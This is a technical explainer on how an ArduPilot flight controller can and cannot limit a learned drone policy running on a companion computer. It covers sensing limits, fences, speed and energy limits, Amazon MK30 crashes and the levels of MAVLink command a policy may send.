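# Using a deterministic flight controller to bound a learned policy on a companion computer

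## The two computers and what it means to bound a policy

An autonomous drone has to stay in the air, which means correcting its motor speeds hundreds of times a second. It also has to decide where to go, and builders increasingly leave that to neural networks that work from camera images. Many drones, and many ground and water robots, therefore carry two computers. The *flight controller* is a microcontroller board whose fixed, hand-written software stabilises the vehicle and drives its motors. The *companion computer* is a separate, far more powerful machine, usually running Linux, that handles vision and planning and sends commands to the flight controller. Software on the companion computer is a *learned policy* if it chooses where or how the vehicle moves and got its behaviour from training rather than from written rules.

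Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it will command when low sun hits a glass façade, but engineers can read the flight controller's code. One idea is therefore to let the policy command anything and rely on the flight controller to keep the vehicle within physical limits. How well this works depends on details of the software, sensors and wiring. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that dates from 2009 and runs on multicopters, aeroplanes, rovers, boats and submarines, is a good place to study those details because its developers publish its code and extensive documentation.

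Suppose a 2 kg quadcopter inspects the outside of buildings. A learned policy on its companion computer takes in camera images and outputs the next movement. The drone's top speed is 10 m/s. Assume that it can brake at 2.5 m/s² and that braking takes hold 0.3 s after something triggers it. At top speed, the drone covers 3 m during that delay. The braking and delay figures are plausible for a vehicle of this size, but a builder would have to measure both on the real airframe.

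### Why the boards are separate

*Companion Computers*, a page in the documentation for PX4, the other widely used open-source autopilot, describes a flight controller that provides "core flight and safety code" and a companion that runs Linux because Linux is the better platform for general software. Memory limits alone would force a division like this. The Cube Orange, a flight controller that many ArduPilot users fly, has a 400 MHz processor, 1 MB of RAM and 2 MB of flash memory, according to ArduPilot's *The Cube Orange/+ With ADSB-In Overview*. PX4's *Holybro Pixhawk Jetson Baseboard* describes a board that holds both a flight controller and a Jetson Orin module with 4 or 16 GB of RAM, thousands of times as much as the Cube has. A vision network with five million weights, at one byte each, would need five times the Cube's RAM just to store the weights.

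Keeping a quadcopter level takes little computation, but the computation has to happen on time. Ordinary Linux shares its processor among many programs and does not guarantee when any one of them will run. The developer of the AuraUAS autopilot timed flight code on a 1,000 MHz Linux board with default settings (*almost but not entirely real time process control on linux*). An average pass through the code took about 7 ms, but writing the log to a slow memory card occasionally held everything up for 200 to 400 ms. A quadcopter does not stay level on its own, so going that long without a motor correction can be enough to lose control of it.

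That result is evidence against careless use of Linux more than against Linux itself. ArduPilot runs on several Linux boards, and the release notes in ArduPilot's *Copter-4.7.0 released!* add a few more. Moore, Tokumaru and colleagues (2025) went further in *ROSflight 2.0* and flew a multirotor with every control loop closed on a Linux companion computer, at 400 Hz, over a serial cable. So a drone can fly without the usual division of work between the two computers.

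The better reason to use two computers is to contain faults. If the companion crashes, runs out of memory or hangs inside an image-processing library, the code that keeps the vehicle level still runs, because it is on a separate processor with its own memory. That processor also has its own power feed if the builder follows the wiring advice in ArduPilot's *NVidia TX2 as a Companion Computer*.

A serial or Ethernet cable connects the two boards, which communicate using MAVLink, a message protocol that ground stations also use. According to ArduPilot's *Companion Computers*, the companion receives all the MAVLink data that the autopilot produces, including GPS position. The companion sends back movement commands, which ArduPilot follows in a flight mode called Guided. The flight controller does not need a steady stream of these commands to keep the vehicle upright. If velocity commands cease,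 the vehicle stops by itself after 3 seconds, according to ArduPilot's *Copter Commands in Guided Mode*.

### From a command to the motors

Suppose the policy outputs a point some way north along the façade, and the companion sends it as a MAVLink message. One reply in the forum thread *Send rate for sending cmd_vel or SET_POSITION_TARGET_LOCAL_NED* recommends sending such messages at 5 to 10 Hz. The flight controller's control code runs much more often, 400 times a second on Pixhawk boards (the family to which most ArduPilot hardware belongs), according to ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*. It therefore runs 40 to 80 times on each command, and in that time the inspection drone flies 1 to 2 m at top speed.

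On each pass, the code works down through a set of nested loops. Every loop compares a target with a measurement and turns the difference, called the error, into a target for the loop beneath it. A P controller, the simplest way to do this, multiplies the error by a constant called the gain. A PID controller adds a term for error that has built up over time and another for how quickly the error is changing. The examples below use round numbers for the gains, for illustration, and set the extra PID terms to zero.

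ArduPilot's *Copter Position Control and Navigation* describes the outer loops, which control position and velocity. Guided mode moves an intermediate target along the path to the commanded point. Suppose this target is 2 m north of the flight controller's estimate of the vehicle's position. With a gain of 1 per second, the position loop outputs a desired velocity of 2 m/s north. If the vehicle is already moving north at 1.5 m/s, the velocity error is 0.5 m/s, which the velocity loop multiplies by a gain of 2 per second to get a desired acceleration of 1 m/s².

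A quadcopter can accelerate sideways only by leaning, since its propellers push along one axis. For level flight the lean angle θ satisfies

a = g · tan θ

where g is 9.81 m/s². An acceleration of 1 m/s² needs a lean of 5.8°.

The attitude loop takes over from there. If the vehicle currently leans 3.8°, the error is 2°, and a gain of 5 turns it into a desired rotation rate of 10° per second. The gyroscope measures 4° per second, so the rotation-rate loop, a PID controller, converts the difference of 6° per second into a demand for more turning effort about that axis. At this stage, the demand is a number without units.

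The last step is motor mixing, in which the mixing code combines the demands for roll, pitch, yaw and throttle into a signal for each motor. To lean north, for example, the vehicle speeds up the motors on its south side and slows those on its north side. The throttle demand comes from a separate chain for height, which goes from height error to climb rate to vertical acceleration to throttle. The four motors cannot satisfy every combination of demands. At full throttle no motor can speed up, so the vehicle can roll only if some of them slow down, and the mixing code has to prioritise one demand over another.

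Nearly all of these loops, including the outer ones, run at 400 Hz, according to a reply in *What is the EKF3 publishing frequency and PIDs loops frequency*. From version 4.7, builders can run the rotation-rate loop at up to 4 kHz (once every 0.25 ms), though ArduPilot's *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning* warns that older processors might not sustain the load.

Each loop in this stack passes the next a number that hand-written code can clip. For example, the parameter ATC_ANGLE_MAX caps the lean angle, so a policy that commands a violent acceleration gets only the permitted lean. In level flight, this also caps horizontal acceleration, through the equation above. The protection depends on where the command enters the stack, because a command sent to a lower loop skips every loop above it and their limits.

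### What each computer can sense

The loops can only be as accurate as the measurements they compare against. ArduPilot gets these from an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's motion from its inertial sensors and keeps correcting the prediction with other readings. The filter produces the *state estimate*, which consists of attitude, velocity and position. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)* lists gyroscopes, accelerometers, compass, GPS, airspeed and barometric pressure as standard inputs, with optical flow (motion over the ground, measured by a small downward camera) and laser rangefinders as options. The Cube Orange has three inertial units, two barometers and a magnetometer on board, and a GPS receiver plugs into it. With two or more inertial units, ArduPilot can run two copies of the filter and use whichever has the more consistent sensor data. This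 check is useful, but it can miss a fault that two sensors share because their readings may still agree.

Nearly everything on that list measures the vehicle's own state. A barometer, for example, can't detect scaffolding ahead. The sensors that detect walls, cables and people are mostly cameras, depth cameras and larger laser scanners. Builders connect these to the companion computer because their data needs heavy processing.

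This division is customary but not required. Version 4.7.0 added drivers for several laser rangefinders and a scanning lidar that feed the flight controller directly, and fitting one gives the lower layer some ability to sense its surroundings. The companion can also compute a position from camera images and send it to the flight controller's state estimate, an arrangement called *external navigation*. The lower layer's position estimate then depends on the computer it is supposed to restrain. The inspection drone has the usual arrangement, with cameras on the companion and inertial sensors, compass, barometer and GPS on the flight controller. It also works close to tall walls, which block and reflect satellite signals.

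### What "deterministic" means here

Engineers often call the flight controller the deterministic half of the system, meaning that it runs fixed rules on a fixed schedule, so the same readings and commands arriving at the same moments produce the same motor outputs. Fixed rules alone do not distinguish the two computers, because a neural network with frozen weights is also a fixed function. The practical difference is that an engineer can read the line of code that caps the lean angle and say what it will do for every possible input, but cannot do the same with a network's five million weights.

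The schedule is not completely rigid. In ArduPilot's developer guide to threading, the main loop waits for a new sample from the inertial sensors and then works through a table of tasks. Each row holds a function, how often it should run, and the longest time it should take. If too little time remains before the next sample, the scheduler skips the task for that round. Stabilisation runs outside the table, in a fast loop that ArduPilot's *Scheduling Code to Run Intermittently* describes as "nearly 100% guaranteed to run at 400Hz". A contributor to the forum thread *What real-time constraints does ardupilot follow?* wrote that "we aren't hard realtime". In a hard real-time system, a single missed deadline counts as a failure. Paparazzi, another open-source autopilot, has a stricter design. Hattenberger (2022) describes a central main loop that acts as a static scheduler and lets each task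 finish before the next begins.

Loop delays of a millisecond or two seem to matter little for keeping a drone away from a boundary. In *scheduler boosting in master for ArduPilot*, Tridgell (2015) reported that copter loops with a target of 2.5 ms had often taken well over 4 ms, because higher-priority sensor drivers woke up at the wrong moment. After two rounds of changes, the loops rarely exceeded 2.6 ms. Lorenz Meier of PX4 replied that users might gain little, since a propeller takes about 10 ms per revolution and cannot change speed every quarter turn. Tridgell answered that late loops could come in bunches and disturb the estimate of gyroscope error, which is a fair point about flying well. But at 10 m/s, an extra 1.5 ms adds only 1.5 cm of travel to the 3 m the drone already covers during the reaction delay. A 400 ms stall would matter, because each one would add 4 m.

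None of this makes the code correct, meaning that it does what its designers intended in every case, or verified, meaning that someone has shown it to be correct by proof or by testing thorough enough to replace proof. A fixed rule with a mistake in it repeats the mistake every time it runs, and the fixes in version 4.7.0 include one that prevents corruption inside the state estimator. If the processor hangs, a watchdog timer restarts it, but ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump* says that this "may or may not save the vehicle".

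### What a bound requires

To *bound* a policy is to ensure that a vehicle starting anywhere in a stated set of physical states stays in that set under every sequence of commands the policy can send, up to the worst one the link can carry. A thousand uneventful flights are evidence that the policy has behaved well so far, but they don't establish a bound, which must also hold for command sequences nobody has yet seen.

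The set has to restrict position and speed together, so that the drone has room to stop before the line from every state in it. Restricting position alone is not enough. A drone on the permitted side, 1 m from the line and flying toward it at 10 m/s, will cross because it will travel 3 m before its braking takes effect.

A flight controller can enforce such a set if it measures the relevant quantity and has enough time and thrust to act on the measurement, and if the layer it limits cannot overrule it.

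The inspection drone's flight controller has a good estimate of lean angle and a usable one of height, but no reading of the distance to the façade. Until impact, it receives the same data whether it is flying at 10 m/s into brickwork or down an open street, so even reliable code cannot tell the two apart. Where a measurement does exist, the controller applies the limit to its estimate, so a 3 m error in estimated position moves the boundary by 3 m.

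Time limits this vehicle more than thrust does, at least in calm air. Hovering takes 19.6 N, the weight of 2 kg. Braking at 2.5 m/s² while holding height takes a lean of about 14° and a total thrust of 20.2 N, only 3% more. A strong gust, a tired battery or a failing motor can reduce the thrust reserve, and the mixer then has to prioritise some demands over others. The control code runs 120 times in the assumed 0.3 s delay, so calculation accounts for very little of it. Most of the delay comes from filtering noisy readings, changing the speed of the motors, and swinging the airframe from a forward lean to a backward one, which a faster processor would hardly shorten.

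The last requirement, that the policy cannot overrule the limit, depends on wiring and permissions, and a design can fail it while meeting the others. ROSflight has a pass-through mode in which commands from the companion skip the microcontroller's control loops and go straight to the mixer. Moore and colleagues suggest using it for, among other things, neural networks that output actuator commands. In that mode the microcontroller still measures attitude and has the motors' full thrust available, but it doesn't bound the policy, because the policy's output reaches the motors without passing through any limit. The remaining safeguard is a human safety pilot, who can take back attitude, throttle or both by radio. ArduPilot's Guided mode does keep the control loops in the path. But MAVLink carries requests to change parameters as well as to move, so if the companion is allowed to raise ATC_ANGLE_MAX,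 the lean limit holds only as long as the companion's software doesn't change it.

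## Sorting hazards by what the flight controller can measure

Before setting any limits, a builder can list the hazards of a flight and the physical quantity that separates the harmful case of each from a harmless one. The quantity is lean angle for a drone that tips too far to hold its height, and distance to the nearest surface ahead for a collision with the façade. The builder then looks for a sensor that measures each quantity and sends the reading to the flight controller without going through the companion computer.

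Some of those readings come from sensors the flight controller already has. Others need an extra sensor, wired directly to the flight controller so that the policy's computer cannot alter the data. For some hazards, no sensor that a small drone can carry gives fixed code a reading it could act on. For the inspection drone, the list might look like this:

| Group | Hazard | Quantity that matters | Sensor |
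|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensors | Leaning too far to hold height | Lean angle | Gyroscopes, accelerometers |
| Own sensors | Tumbling | Rotation rate | Gyroscopes |
| Own sensors | Flying too fast | Speed over the ground | GPS, accelerometers |
| Own sensors | Climbing too high | Height above take-off point | Barometer |
| Own sensors | Leaving the site | Position | GPS |
| Own sensors | Running out of power in the air | Battery voltage, charge used | Power sensor |
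| Added sensor | Hitting the façade | Distance ahead | Forward laser rangefinder |
| Added sensor | Descending onto a balcony | Distance below | Downward laser rangefinder |
| Not measurable | Hitting a person | Where people are | None |
| Not measurable | Hitting a thin wire | Where the wire runs | None reliable |
| Not measurable | Inspecting the wrong building | Which building the client meant | None |
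| Not measurable | A flight that should not happen | Whether the tenants agreed, for example | None |

The table shows only whether the flight controller can measure each hazard. If a motor fails, a quadcopter's gyroscopes register the tumble at once, but the three remaining motors may not be able to stop it.

### Hazards the sensors cover

ArduPilot's built-in protections deal mostly with the vehicle's own condition. The documentation for QGroundControl, a ground-station program, lists events that can trigger an ArduPilot *failsafe*, an action the flight controller takes by itself. They include a lost radio link, an unreliable state estimate, lost GPS, heavy vibration, a crash and, on submarines, a leak. ArduPilot's *Failsafe* says the copter versions are meant to ease recovery and prevent wandering when "vehicle control is lost". A policy can fly the inspection drone into a wall without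 losing control in this sense. If the links work, the battery has charge and the state estimate is sound, none of these failsafes should trigger before the impact.

Readings can be wrong even for quantities in the first group. A barometer infers height from air pressure, so a weather change of one hectopascal looks like a height change of about 8 m. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes a December 2024 test in which two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed because of incorrect altitude indications. According to ArduPilot's *Vibration Failsafe*, vibration above 60 m/s² can push the accelerometers past their range, and the state estimator then cannot calculate climb rate accurately. In severe cases the vehicle may climb rapidly. ArduPilot responds by switching to a different method of controlling height, without changing the flight mode.

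ArduPilot also compares sensors to check how reliable its own estimate is. If the GPS position jumps while the accelerometers register no sudden acceleration, for example, the filter treats its position estimate as less reliable. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes scores from 0 (very trustworthy) to 1 (very untrustworthy) for compass, position and velocity. The failsafe triggers when any two scores stay above a set threshold for one second. The inspection drone can fly 10 m in that second, so a position limit needs a margin for distance flown on a bad estimate.

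An added rangefinder helps with the façade only if its range exceeds the drone's stopping distance. A laser rangefinder can miss a window because the pulse may pass through the glass or reflect off it at an angle and never return. The sensor also has to point in the direction of travel, which a single forward beam does not do when the policy commands sideways flight along the wall.

A sensor that could in principle detect a hazard, such as a thin wire, may not be enough to move that hazard up the table. If a scanning laser takes one reading per degree, neighbouring readings are 17 cm apart at a range of 10 m. A narrow beam then has about a 6% chance per sweep of hitting a vertical cable 1 cm thick. Repeated sweeps improve the odds as the drone gets closer, but the drone then has less room to brake. A horizontal cable just above or below the plane of the scan may never return a pulse.

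Two accidents a year apart involved such cables. FLYING reports that on 18 November 2025 an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. It damaged its propellers but made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which an onboard perception system looks for a clear place to land. *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone near Detroit came up beneath a fiber-optic cable after a delivery, lost a propeller and crashed into a neighbour's garage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened investigations into both accidents.

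### Why better code does not help

The flight controller's inability to tell a wall from an open street follows from how it computes its outputs. Suppose the policy commands a point 40 m north on two flights, one along an open street and one with a façade 30 m ahead, and the sensor readings match until impact. Whatever its code does, the flight controller computes its motor outputs u from the sensor readings y and the commands c it has received so far:

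u(t) = F(y(0), …, y(t); c(0), …, c(t))

If both histories are the same, F gives the same outputs, so the flight controller brakes on both flights or on neither. If it brakes on both, nobody can use the drone in an open street, and if it brakes on neither, the drone hits the wall.

This argument depends only on the information F receives, so it applies to every possible F. A faster processor, a proof that the code is correct, or a neural network in place of the fixed rules would not help if the inputs stayed the same.

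One objection is that real readings are never quite identical. A wall blocks some satellite signals, and air from the propellers rebounds off it and nudges the airframe. But the same reasoning holds approximately when the readings are merely similar. Let d be the largest difference that any yes-or-no test on the readings and commands can show between the two situations, measured as a difference in the probability of "yes". Since "brake now" is such a test,

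P(brake | wall) − P(brake | open street) ≤ d

If d is 0.1, a controller that brakes on 95% of flights toward a wall must also brake on at least 85% of flights down an open street. Air rebounding off a wall is noticeable only very close to it, long after a drone at 10 m/s should have started to brake. Weak satellite reception can be a sign of a wall, but trees or a bridge could also cause it.

The policy's commands carry some information about obstacles, but not enough to support a bound on collisions. A well-trained policy slows down when its cameras show a façade nearby, so its commands would differ between the two flights, and many collisions become less likely. But when the policy fails to recognise the wall and commands full speed, its commands match those for an open street. The companion could also report obstacle distances to the flight controller, but then the limit is only as trustworthy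 as the companion's data.

### Making an unseen hazard measurable

A builder can get around the argument by choosing a cruder limit that excludes both cases, so the flight controller doesn't have to distinguish them. Suppose the client puts barriers around the foot of the building and keeps everyone out. The builder then sets a *fence*, a boundary stored in the flight controller, to match the barriers, with a margin for braking and position error. The flight controller still cannot detect a person, but it can measure whether the drone is inside the fence, and if nobody is inside, a drone that stays there cannot hit anyone.

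The same method works for some other hazards at the bottom of the table. A fence around the correct building keeps the drone away from the neighbouring ones. If someone surveys the cables on a site, the builder can exclude the space around them. A flight that should not happen is harder to prevent, because an inspection that the tenants refused can follow exactly the same path as a legitimate one. A crude limit is to require a person to switch on the motors before each flight, which leaves the judgement to that person.

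These limits make the drone less useful because they also block harmless flights. If the client has twelve façades and can close the ground below only four of them, the drone can do only a third of the job. Flying slowly everywhere also drains the battery. A 1,200 m inspection path takes 2 minutes at 10 m/s but 10 minutes at 2 m/s, which may be half of a small quadcopter's flight time. Whether these losses are acceptable depends on the work. A fence might block almost no useful flights in a survey of an empty quarry, but a delivery drone that could fly only over closed ground would have few customers.

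The fence also relies on the site still being empty, which the flight controller cannot check. Somebody has to confirm that the site is empty before the flight and make sure it stays empty.

### The crane at Tolleson

Amazon's drone operation in Tolleson, Arizona, depended on a similar assumption about a route. A factual report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), republished on the independent site NTSB Reports, describes what happened there on 1 October 2025. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding rooftops each morning and again around midday. That day's morning scan, at about 06:58, found nothing that would have interrupted flights. Between 07:30 and 08:00, a mobile crane went up about 1.25 miles (2 km) northeast of the drones' base. Its operator later estimated that it had reached about 197 ft (60 m), and the drones' planned route ran at about 200 ft.

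At about 09:49 an MK30 hit the crane's boom. The crane operator stopped work and was assessing the strike when another MK30 hit the stationary crane at about 09:58. Both drones were substantially damaged, and a battery caught fire on the ground.

The scan was almost three hours old at the time of the first strike, and the crane had been standing for nearly two of those hours. The next scan was not due until about midday, so the crane could have stood near the route for about four hours before a crew looked again. More frequent scans would shorten that delay but could not eliminate it.

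The usual flight-control readings would not have revealed the crane, because height, heading, speed and position are the same on a clear route as on one with a boom across it. Both drones would also have stayed inside a fence drawn around the planned route until the collision. This applies whether or not the MK30 runs ArduPilot.

The first MK30's recorded track ended at 09:49:03. According to the second record on NTSB Reports, the next drone left the base at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes later. Its flight controller could not have detected the loss with anything on board, but an operator's fleet software could hold the next departure when a drone vanishes mid-route. Neither record establishes whether Amazon's staff or software had noticed the loss before the second drone left.

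Amazon completed an internal review within about a day. Its spokesperson said the company was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", as Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Amazon still added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, disagreed with Amazon's assessment. FLYING quotes its argument that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists".

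These positions are compatible if Amazon never designed the MK30 to detect a crane while cruising. Both drones could then have worked as designed, and the system as a whole would still have had a serious gap. The second strike makes a random hardware fault an unlikely explanation. But two drones of the same design on the same route would share any blind spot, so the repetition is weak evidence about how often the design fails.

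The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause and do not mention the drones' perception systems, so it is unknown whether the detect-and-avoid system was active during cruise, registered the boom or commanded any manoeuvre. DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* predicted that investigators would look closely at these systems, which the MK30 is designed to use. The first drone's data stops about 150 ft (46 m) west of the crane, with the drone still heading east at about 200 ft. At the MK30's top cruising speed of 73 mph, it would have covered that distance in about 1.4 seconds, for which the NTSB published no track.

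The heights also differ. The crane operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 ft, well below the altitude in the drones' data. The second drone's track shows a drop from about 200 ft to 60 ft in four seconds, ending on the far side of the crane. This is consistent with the drone striking the boom near 200 ft and falling, which would mean the operator's estimate was low. However, FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the descent began before the impact.

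The accident has since become part of an argument over regulation. FLYING later reported that an MK30 had crashed into a Texas apartment building, and said the pilots' association was citing the repeated failures against Part 108, a proposed US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule would let operators replace human observers with automated detection, so they would depend on the drone to detect what its flight controller cannot. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

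### How much harm a speed limit prevents

Even when the flight controller cannot prevent a collision with an obstacle it cannot detect, it can limit how hard the drone hits by capping its speed. A drone's kinetic energy is ½mv², so a 2 kg drone carries 100 J at 10 m/s and 25 J at 5 m/s.

US rules for flying small drones over people give some idea of how much impact energy is too much. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) created four categories of such flights. Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, summarises the first three as limiting the energy that reaches a person and the fourth as limiting the likelihood of an accident. Category 1 is for drones under 250 g. The FAA's *Category 2 operations* requires that any injury from an impact be less severe than a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 J) of energy. *Category 3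 operations*, in the eCFR (the online version of the federal regulations) as of June 2026, sets the equivalent figure at 25 foot-pounds (about 34 J).

At full speed, the inspection drone carries about three times the Category 3 figure and nearly seven times the Category 2 figure. It might still qualify, because the rules concern injury and a drone that crumples or bounces off transfers only part of its energy. As a rough guide, a 2 kg drone carries less than 34 J below 5.8 m/s and less than 15 J below 3.9 m/s.

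A drone near the top of a building also has potential energy. A fall from height h releases mgh, which is about 590 J for 2 kg at 30 m. Without air resistance, the drone would reach the ground at 24 m/s, more than twice its permitted speed. Drag would remove some of this energy. Lowering the speed limit from 10 to 5.8 m/s reduces the energy of a level collision by about 66 J, to 34 J, but it does not reduce the energy released by a fall, which reaches 34 J from a height of only 1.7 m.

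A gentle collision can also cause a fall. At 1 m/s the inspection drone has only 1 J of kinetic energy, but if it brushes a cable and loses a propeller, as the Amazon drone near Detroit did, it gains more energy as it falls. A speed limit therefore bounds the energy of the first contact but not of any impact that follows. A height limit would bound the energy of the fall, but a drone restricted to 1.7 m cannot inspect the upper floors of a building. For this job, it is more practical to keep people out of the area below, with a margin for how far a falling drone can drift.

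Mass affects both figures. DroneDJ reports that the MK30 weighs more than 80 pounds (36 kg). Ignoring drag, a drone of that weight falling from 200 ft would hit the ground with about 22,000 J of energy. At Tolleson, the wreckage landed on a commercial site.

Some harm has little to do with speed or height. Categories 2 and 3 both prohibit exposed rotating parts that would lacerate skin, so a quadcopter with bare propellers fails that requirement even while hovering. Batteries are also a hazard. A full 74 watt-hour pack, a plausible size for the inspection drone, stores about 266,000 J, roughly 450 times the energy of the 30 m fall. Medical staff examined one person for smoke inhalation after the Tolleson fire, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating*.

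## Choosing which commands the policy may send

A command skips the limits of every loop above the one it enters, so the builder has to choose the lowest loop the policy may send commands to. If the policy sends positions, hand-written code handles all the flight control. If it sends rotation rates, the policy handles most of the flight control itself, which permits sharper manoeuvres but bypasses most of the limits.

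### The ladder of Guided-mode commands

Support for MAVLink's movement commands varies between autopilots, according to MAVLink's *Offboard Control Interface*. In Guided mode, ArduPilot accepts the commands below, from highest level to lowest. "Height" means the separate chain of loops that ends in the throttle demand.

| Command | Loops the flight controller still closes | Limits that still apply | Limits that are gone or need a test |
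|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, velocity, attitude, rotation rate, height | Speed, climb and descent rate, lean angle | None |
| Velocity | The same, around a moving position target | Lean angle | No stopping point; speed caps need a test |
| Acceleration | The same, around targets built up from the acceleration | Lean angle | No stopping point; speed can keep growing |
| Attitude with climb rate | Attitude, rotation rate, height | Climb and descent rate, while thrust suffices | Horizontal speed; lean cap needs a test |
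| Attitude with raw thrust | Attitude, rotation rate | Only the motors' own range | Speed in every direction; lean cap needs a test |
| Rotation rates | Rotation rate, plus height unless thrust is raw | Climb and descent rate unless thrust is raw | Horizontal speed, lean angle |

With a position command, the policy chooses only the destination. The flight controller chooses the speed, up to the limit set by WP_SPD (10 m/s by default), and slows the vehicle before it arrives. A velocity command has no destination, so the vehicle keeps going until a new command arrives or a timeout stops it. Acceleration commands restrict the vehicle even less, since a steady 2 m/s² would take the inspection drone to 20 m/s in ten seconds if air resistance allowed it.

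Two entries in the table need testing because the documentation doesn't settle them. ArduPilot's *Guided Mode* describes WP_SPD as the maximum horizontal speed but doesn't specify whether it clips a faster velocity command. ArduPilot's list of movement commands mentions no cap on lean angle for attitude targets. A builder can test both in a simulator, and until then should assume that the flight controller caps neither command. The companion can also request a different speed in flight with a DO_CHANGE_SPEED message, so a builder who relies on WP_SPD has to consider that message too.

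To block lower-level commands, any filter between the policy and the flight controller has to check each message's type mask as well as its type. The type mask is a field that marks which numbers the vehicle should ignore. Position, velocity and acceleration share one message type, in which a mask of 3576 makes the message a position command and 3527 makes it a velocity command. Attitude and rotation rates share a second message type in the same way.

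Even position commands leave room for simple mistakes. The local position message measures z downward, so a point 10 m above the origin has a z value of −10, and a sign error sends the drone toward the ground. Another field sets the frame of reference, which determines whether the same numbers mean 10 m north of the origin or 10 m ahead of the vehicle. If the inspection drone is 60 m north of its origin and facing north, choosing the origin frame by mistake sends it 50 m back instead of 10 m forward. The flight controller would carry out either mistake smoothly and within its speed limit.

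### Options that remove corrections

The GUID_OPTIONS parameter changes how Guided mode treats commands. Each option has a value, and the parameter holds the sum of the values of the enabled options.

Adding 16 disables correction of horizontal position errors, and adding 32 disables correction of velocity errors. ArduPilot suggests disabling position correction for external controllers that send targets rapidly and already include the correction in them. Suppose the inspection drone is flying along the façade on velocity commands when a gust pushes it 1 m toward the wall. With position correction on and a gain of 1 per second, the flight controller adds a velocity away from the wall, initially 1 m/s, until the drone is back on its line. With position correction off, the drone resumes the commanded velocity 1 m closer to the wall, and the policy has to detect and correct the shift.

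Adding 8 changes how ArduPilot interprets the attitude message's thrust field, which runs from 0 to 1. Normally the field sets a climb rate: 0.5 holds height, 1 climbs at the maximum set rate and 0 descends at the maximum set rate. Mackay (2015), who introduced the command in *set-attitude-target support in Guided mode*, described it as "much like AltHold", a mode in which a pilot controls the lean and the autopilot controls height. With option 8, the field sets thrust directly, so a policy that sends 0 to descend closes the throttle and the drone falls.

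Even a command of 0.5 is no longer safe. If full thrust is twice the drone's weight, half thrust holds it in a hover on a fresh battery. Once the battery weakens and maximum thrust falls by 10%, the same command makes the drone accelerate downward at about 1 m/s², and no height loop corrects it. A reply in the forum thread *SET_ATTITUDE_TARGET with Guided_No_GPS, lack of documentation* recommends option 8 for external systems that can calculate the thrust themselves.

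Adding 64 makes the flight controller plan a smooth path to each position target. ArduPilot can then also use its own route planners, Bendy Ruler and Dijkstra, to go around obstacles it has data on, but the policy can no longer update its target quickly.

ArduPilot also has a variant of Guided mode called Guided_NoGPS, which accepts only the attitude message. This removes the top three rungs of the ladder and their speed limit. The variant also cannot hold position, and without a position estimate the flight controller can't enforce a horizontal fence. A drone that works beside walls that block satellite signals can stay in ordinary Guided mode if the builder can supply position through external navigation.

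### One faulty command at three levels

Suppose the inspection drone is hovering when a scaling fault in the policy turns "go forward" into "go forward fast". Its lean cap is 30°. Braking takes 14°, and the rest leaves room for wind. Its four motors can produce a total thrust of 39.2 N, twice its weight. The figures below ignore air resistance, the time the drone takes to tilt and any separate limit on acceleration.

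If the policy sends velocities, the fault might produce a command of 50 m/s. Even if WP_SPD clips this to 10 m/s, the velocity loop (with the gain of 2 per second used earlier) calculates an acceleration of 20 m/s², which would require a lean of 64°. The cap holds the lean at 30°, so the drone accelerates at 5.7 m/s². The height loops raise total thrust from 19.6 to 22.7 N to stop it sinking. After one second, the drone has moved 2.8 m horizontally, is still at its original height, and is moving at 5.7 m/s.

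If the policy sends attitudes with raw thrust, the same fault might produce a 70° lean at full power. If the lean cap does not apply, the attitude loop holds the drone at exactly 70° and the motors deliver their full 39.2 N. After one second, the drone has flown 9 m forward and dropped 1.5 m, and its forward speed is 18 m/s. Its kinetic energy is about 350 J, compared with 32 J for the velocity command. Sending a climb rate instead of raw thrust would not prevent the drop, because holding height at 70° takes 57 N, which is more than the motors can deliver.

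If the policy sends rotation rates, it might command a forward pitch of 200° per second at full thrust. The rate loop follows that command precisely. After 0.9 s the drone is upside down, moving forward at 11 m/s and downward at 9 m/s, and its propellers are pushing it toward the ground.

In all three cases, every remaining loop works correctly, but none prevents a collision with the façade. With the velocity command, though, the motion has a known maximum acceleration, so a builder can calculate a stopping distance.

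### What racing drones gain from lower-level commands

Researchers who race drones accept these risks because high-level commands make their drones slower and less precise. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compares policies that differ only in the type of command they send. They share one network design and were trained to follow set paths using velocities, total thrust with rotation rates, or a separate thrust for each motor. On the fastest path, which peaks at 14 m/s, a perfectly modelled simulated drone strayed by an average of 198 cm with velocity commands, 12 cm with total thrust and rotation rates, and 9 cm with motor thrusts.

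They then tested the policies in a more realistic simulator with a delay of 20 ms. The average error on that path was 177 cm for policies that sent velocities and 15 cm for those that sent rotation rates. On each of the four fastest paths, at least one of the ten motor-thrust policies crashed. The real drone had a communication delay of 60 ms, which ruled out the motor-thrust policies. The delay affects them most because a motor command is out of date when it arrives, whereas a rotation-rate loop on the vehicle can use fresh gyroscope readings to correct a disturbance.

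*OmniDrones* (2023), a simulation platform for training drones, produced a similar ranking. Motor and rotation-rate commands gave the best results. Velocity commands did worse on tasks that need fine control, although better tuning of the lower-level control loops might have narrowed the gap.

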